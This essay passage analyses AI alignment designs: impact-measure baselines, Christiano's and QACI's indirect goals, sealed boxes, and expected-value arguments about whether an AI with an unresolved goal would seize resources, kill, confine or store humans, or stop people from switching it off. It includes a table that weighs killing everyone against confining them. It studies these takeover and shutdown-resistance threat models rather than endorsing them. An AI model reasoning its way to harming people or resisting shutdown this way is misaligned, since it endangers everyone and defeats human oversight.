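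"Doing nothing" is harder to define for an AI that has been acting for years. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with a world in which it had done nothing since the start. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, because under the first comparison their agent might rescue a vase to collect a reward, then smash it to bring the world back to how it would have been. With their penalty, the first comparison could also give an AI that had cured a fatal disease a reason to let the patients die after all. But comparing only from the present moment has a flaw too. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Once the door is open, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to go back.

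Either comparison would give people some room to make their own irreversible choices, which option value alone does not. But it would also stop the AI from counting the loss if people were about to ruin the future themselves. Designers who added it would accept some risk to the future in exchange for people's freedom. Without such a comparison, an AI that maximized expected value over possible verdicts would accept that risk only if it expected the extrapolated people to value the freedom more than avoiding the risk.

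## Does working out the goal give the agent reasons to harm people?

An AI that thinks its goal might turn out to protect people will leave them alone unless it has enough to gain by harming them. A powerful AI with almost any goal has something to gain by doing so. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources, so even a harmless goal could have very harmful side effects. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call his argument intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical, and set out to make it mathematical in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

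An unresolved goal may strengthen these reasons. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, the 2012 discussion of Christiano's design, one participant raised this fear about AIs that would become friendly only eventually. Another pointed out that CEV is complicated enough to have the same problem. The reply was that designers of other friendly AIs might at least have some technical understanding of human values at launch, which could be enough to avoid carnage. An AI that had to wait for a simulated team's answer would have no moral guidance in the meantime.

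### Computing power

Someone in the same discussion complained that Christiano's plan called for enormous computers. Another participant replied that the AI doesn't have to run the program that defines its goal, only reason about what the program would probably output. A commenter accepted this in principle but warned that in practice the AI might need to run the program, and then it "might eat the universe" to get the computing power. Someone else added, sardonically, that it might find it convenient to use people's minds as part of the hardware.

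In a second discussion, *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a critic predicted that an AI with such a goal would eventually report that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful than the one it had. Another participant replied, "A probabilistic answer will suffice." People can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and it would be odd if a strong AI could not.

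In Christiano's design, the AI could not finish the computation even by consuming the universe, because the definition assumes a computer with no limits. More hardware would only improve its estimate. A better estimate could still be valuable, since an AI that knew more about the verdict might make much better use of a galaxy. But it would not need the Earth for this. If it captured the Sun's whole output and spent a thousand years on its estimate, leaving the Earth its sunlight would add about 14 seconds.

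Another reply is that the AI's goal is to make U high, and learning U is only a means to that end. If the extrapolated people would want the living protected, killing the living to learn this would defeat the purpose of learning it. A doctor has a similar reason not to order a diagnostic test that would kill the patient. An AI that follows Christiano's goal should therefore judge any seizure of resources by its current estimate of U, without waiting for a better one. This reply depends on the current estimate already being good enough to count against the seizure.

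It also fails for designs in which the AI must run a program before doing anything else, such as the 2012 variant in which the AI eventually hands control to a simulated research team. The participant who suggested this variant expected that, until the handover, the AI would care about simulating the team and not about saving lives outside. Even if the simulation went well, the team might take control of a world where nobody was left alive.

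The AI might use some of the extra computing to simulate people in detail, and those simulated people might deserve moral concern. Another participant worried that if simulated people counted as much as real ones, the simulated people would soon outnumber the real ones. The AI might then neglect real people or treat them as test subjects for its simulations. It could avoid some of this by predicting what people would conclude without simulating anyone in enough detail for the simulation to have experiences, but its estimate might be less accurate.

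### Why QACI needs a sealed box

Leake wants to seal QACI's AI in a box because it would otherwise kill everyone for their computing power. The formula scores only the action that the AI returns, so if the AI took over every computer on Earth while it was still calculating, the takeover would not lower the score. The AI could do this without knowing that the formula describes its surroundings. Leake thinks it might also destroy itself by accident, since it would not understand that it was part of the world.

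The seal is meant to leave the AI no other way to affect anything outside, so that the formula can account for the consequences that matter. A participant in 2012 had seen the need for this kind of confinement, because without it designers might launch AIs that would eventually become friendly but would at first be as dangerous as hostile ones.

Sealing the AI has drawbacks, though. A sealed AI can't ask people how they think. In Leake's dialogue, the character who suggests asking them doesn't expect the AI to rely on people much, and mentions them mainly to show that reasonable guesses are possible, so a large library of human writing inside the box might do instead. The AI would also have only the computing power its designers had put in the box. Another participant in 2012 wasn't worried about the world being destroyed, but did worry that an AI with a realistic amount of initial computing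 power might not manage to do anything.

Leake expects the action the first AI returns to build and launch a second AI, which would operate outside the box. The first AI would have to choose a successor that gathered its own resources without harming people, relying on whatever estimate it had reached inside the box. Sealing the first AI in protects people from it, but also limits how well it can make the choice that their safety from the second AI depends on.

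### The price of leaving the Earth alone

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a very small target. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as its orbit:

(πR²) / (4πd²) = (R / 2d)²

With an Earth radius R of 6,371 km and a distance d of 149.6 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10^−10, or less than half a billionth.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, uses almost exactly this figure to argue that AIs would not spare people just because doing so would take few resources. He imagines AIs enclosing the Sun in a Dyson shell, a structure that captures its light, and compares asking them to leave a hole for the Earth to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion. Arnault would refuse, even though he could easily afford it.

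A comment under another copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, quotes the condition on this claim, that the superintelligences "don't care about you". Arnault has no reason to think he owes a stranger $77.18. He would pay if he thought there was even a one in a hundred chance that he owed it and would lose a million dollars by refusing. An AI that takes a protective verdict seriously is in a similar position. If killing everyone would lose 1% of the value of the best future under that verdict, and the Sun's light were all the AI could ever have, sparing the Earth's share would be worthwhile as long as the AI gave the verdict more than about a one in 22 million chance of being right.

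Keeping people alive would take more than letting sunlight reach the Earth. A shell inside the Earth's orbit would eventually have to release the energy it captured as heat. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy from the shell as it now receives from the Sun, on top of the sunlight coming through the hole. Doubling the energy the planet absorbs would make it nearly 50 °C hotter, before any feedback from clouds or water vapour. The AI would therefore have to direct its waste heat away from the Earth. If this and everything else people needed took a millionth of the Sun's output, over 2,000 times as much energy as the sunlight alone, a credence of one in 10,000 would still be enough to justify providing it.

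These estimates also assume that people stay on Earth. They could live and run their own affairs there, but they might also want to settle other planets or build things that need far more energy. If they took 1% of the Sun's output and the AI counted this as a complete loss, it would lose as much by respecting their freedom as it would by killing them under the protective verdict. The AI might not count it that way, since the extrapolated people could think that projects the living chose were a good use of the energy. But Earth's tiny share of sunlight shows only that the AI would give up little by letting people survive there. It doesn't show how much the AI would give up by allowing them wider freedom.

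### When the AI is in a hurry

Until the AI can collect sunlight in space, nearly all the power plants, mines and factories it can use are on the Earth, so people compete with it for much more than a billionth of its resources. It might also harm them without wanting to. If it used nuclear fusion on the Earth's surface to generate 1,200 trillion watts, about 60 times humanity's present energy use, the heat would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C.

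The agent would have less to gain from people and other living things themselves. Burning every living thing on Earth would release only about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in a day or two. The agent would gain more from no longer having to work around people while building the first factories and rockets.

Suppose working around the people alive now delayed the AI by ten years. By Ord's estimate, the delay would lose two billionths of the future's value. Assume again that killing everyone would lose 1% of that value under a protective verdict. An AI that gave this verdict a probability above one in five million would then accept the delay. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to harm people, unless the AI compares verdicts on a scale where one present life is worth the same under each.

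A ten-year delay matters far more if someone else is racing the AI. If working around people raised the chance of losing everything to a hostile rival by two percentage points, the expected loss would be 2% of the future's value, about ten million times the loss from the delay itself. This loss doesn't depend on how much sunlight people use, since one person who never left a small flat could cause it by helping to launch the rival.

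### People as evidence

An AI trying to work out what frozen people would want can learn from people alive now, especially if some of them are the same people at a later age. This gives it a reason to keep them alive, but the reason applies to few of them and disappears once the AI has recorded what they can teach it.

The AI's need for evidence is only a reason to keep a sample of humanity. If it were estimating what share of people hold a certain view, a random sample of 1,000 people would usually be accurate to within about three percentage points, and a sample of a million to within a tenth of a point. Asking eight billion more people would improve the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. If the goal depends on one frozen user, the AI might learn a great deal from her living self and a few hundred people who knew her, but very little more from a farmer on another continent.

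A defender of these designs could answer that the AI doesn't know which questions it will need to ask later. A written record of Anna's opinions contains only her answers to questions she has been asked, whereas Anna can respond to an argument that nobody has thought of yet. People with unusual lives may also know things that a random sample would miss. Both points give the AI a reason to keep more people alive, and free enough to live in different ways, but that reason weakens as its models of people improve.

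An AI with nothing more to learn from people would have no reason to harm them unless it gained something by doing so, and it might have other reasons to keep them. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that horses are still around after losing their economic use because some humans enjoy having them. Similarly, it argues, an AI that cared about people and preferred them to whatever it could build from the same matter would not kill them.

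What happened to horses is only partly reassuring. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Human affection kept some horses in existence, but far fewer than before, and their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. If the extrapolated people felt about the living as people feel about horses, they might want a well-kept population of a few million. To protect everyone, they would have to care about each person alive, which is more than wanting some people to exist.

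The essay also considers the hope that an AI would care about people "at least a tiny bit", enough to leave them alone. An AI with an unresolved goal could treat people well without being fond of them, because it thought the extrapolated people might want it to. Instead of caring a tiny bit, it would think there was a small chance that the extrapolated people would want living people protected. That small chance can be enough when sparing people requires giving up very little, but not when people are dangerous.

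### People as records

Option value protects people less if the AI expects to be able to undo their deaths. An AI that could scan people completely might keep the scans and re-create the people if the verdict turned out to favor protecting them. If it could also run a scan and ask the simulated person new questions, the scan could replace the living person as evidence too.

Nobody can scan a living human brain in that much detail today, but storing the results would be easy for an AI that could. Suppose a scan needs ten bytes for each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in a brain. Scans of everyone alive would then take about 8 × 10^24 bytes. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported a method of storing data in DNA at 2.15 × 10^17 bytes per gram. At that density, the DNA needed to store everyone's scans would weigh about 40 tonnes.

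Records don't weaken the argument for waiting as much as this might suggest. In the earlier example of option value, the AI gave 60% credence to a verdict under which replacing people with happier minds would gain 0.01 and 40% to one under which it would lose 0.01. Now let r be the share of that loss that re-creating people would make good. An AI that replaced people immediately but kept records would expect

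0.6 × 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.01 × (1 − r)

If the AI waited a century to learn which verdict was right, its expected value would be 0.6 × 0.01, minus about 0.00000002 for the delay. Replacing people immediately is better only if r is above 0.999995. The AI would have to be almost certain that a re-created person is the one who died, that the records were complete and would last, and that the extrapolated people would not mind a century in which everyone was dead. A doubt of one in 200,000 about any of these would make it wait.

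The AI has reason for much more doubt than that. Philosophers disagree about whether a re-created person has been protected at all, and the extrapolated people might decide either way. A record can also decay, and if a rival defeated the AI, perhaps nobody would ever bring the people back. So if the AI stands to gain only time, being able to store people changes very little.

### Rivals and the off-switch

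People who are alive and free can build another AI or switch this one off. The essay *Prediction* argues that an AI that wanted only to make as many squiggles (a worthless shape) as it could would probably concentrate on becoming more intelligent first, because otherwise it might waste resources on a bad plan or lose to a more intelligent rival. The AI could never be completely sure that no other superintelligence existed, so it would keep improving itself until further improvement would lower its chance of making the most squiggles in the time left.

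An AI that is still working out its goal has even less reason than the squiggle-maker to turn from defence to other work early. The squiggle-maker gives up some squiggles for every hour it spends on defence, but an AI that doesn't yet know what to build gives up much less. It might therefore put most of its early effort into security, when it has the least evidence about what the extrapolated people want.

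If free people had a 1% chance of ruining the future, removing that risk would be worth 0.01. The choice between confining people and killing them could then depend on whether the AI could store them. The table adds storage to the earlier made-up example, which compared killing people, confining them and only stopping them from building rival AIs.

| What the AI does | Risk removed | Expected loss | Net |
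|---|---|---|---|
| Stops people from building rivals | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 |
| Confines everyone | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.0081 |
| Kills everyone without keeping records | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0005 |
| Kills everyone, with records that make good half the loss | 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 |
| Kills everyone, with records that make good 90% of the loss | 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |

Without good records, the AI would choose the mildest measure. If it believed that re-creation would make up for more than about 88% of the loss, it would store everyone instead, because people in storage can't launch anything. When it had only time to gain, it had to be almost certain of this, but here ordinary confidence is enough. Dangerous people and good records together are therefore much worse for the living than either alone.

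The figures assume that any loss of control by the AI means losing everything of value. That is reasonable if a careless company launches a hostile AI that destroys whatever the extrapolated people would value, but less so if people switch the AI off and govern themselves. The extrapolated people might think that future nearly as good as the one the AI would have built, and an AI that expected this would have less reason to resist being switched off.

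Suppose the extrapolated people would consider a future run by the living 90% as good as the best one, and the only danger is a 1% chance that the living will take control. The expected loss from leaving the living free is then 0.001 instead of 0.01. Confining everyone would have an expected loss of 0.0019, more than it could prevent. The milder measure would still be worthwhile if it worked as well against this danger. If the extrapolated people considered that future 99% as good, the expected loss from leaving the living free would be only 0.0001, and even the milder measure would cause slightly more loss than it prevented.

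An AI that reasoned this way could work hard to stop people from launching a hostile rival and still let them switch it off. But the 99% is the extrapolated people's judgement of the living, and it might be harsh. If frozen people from several generations back would dislike what their descendants had become, they would think less of a future run by them, and the AI would have more reason to stop those descendants from switching it off.
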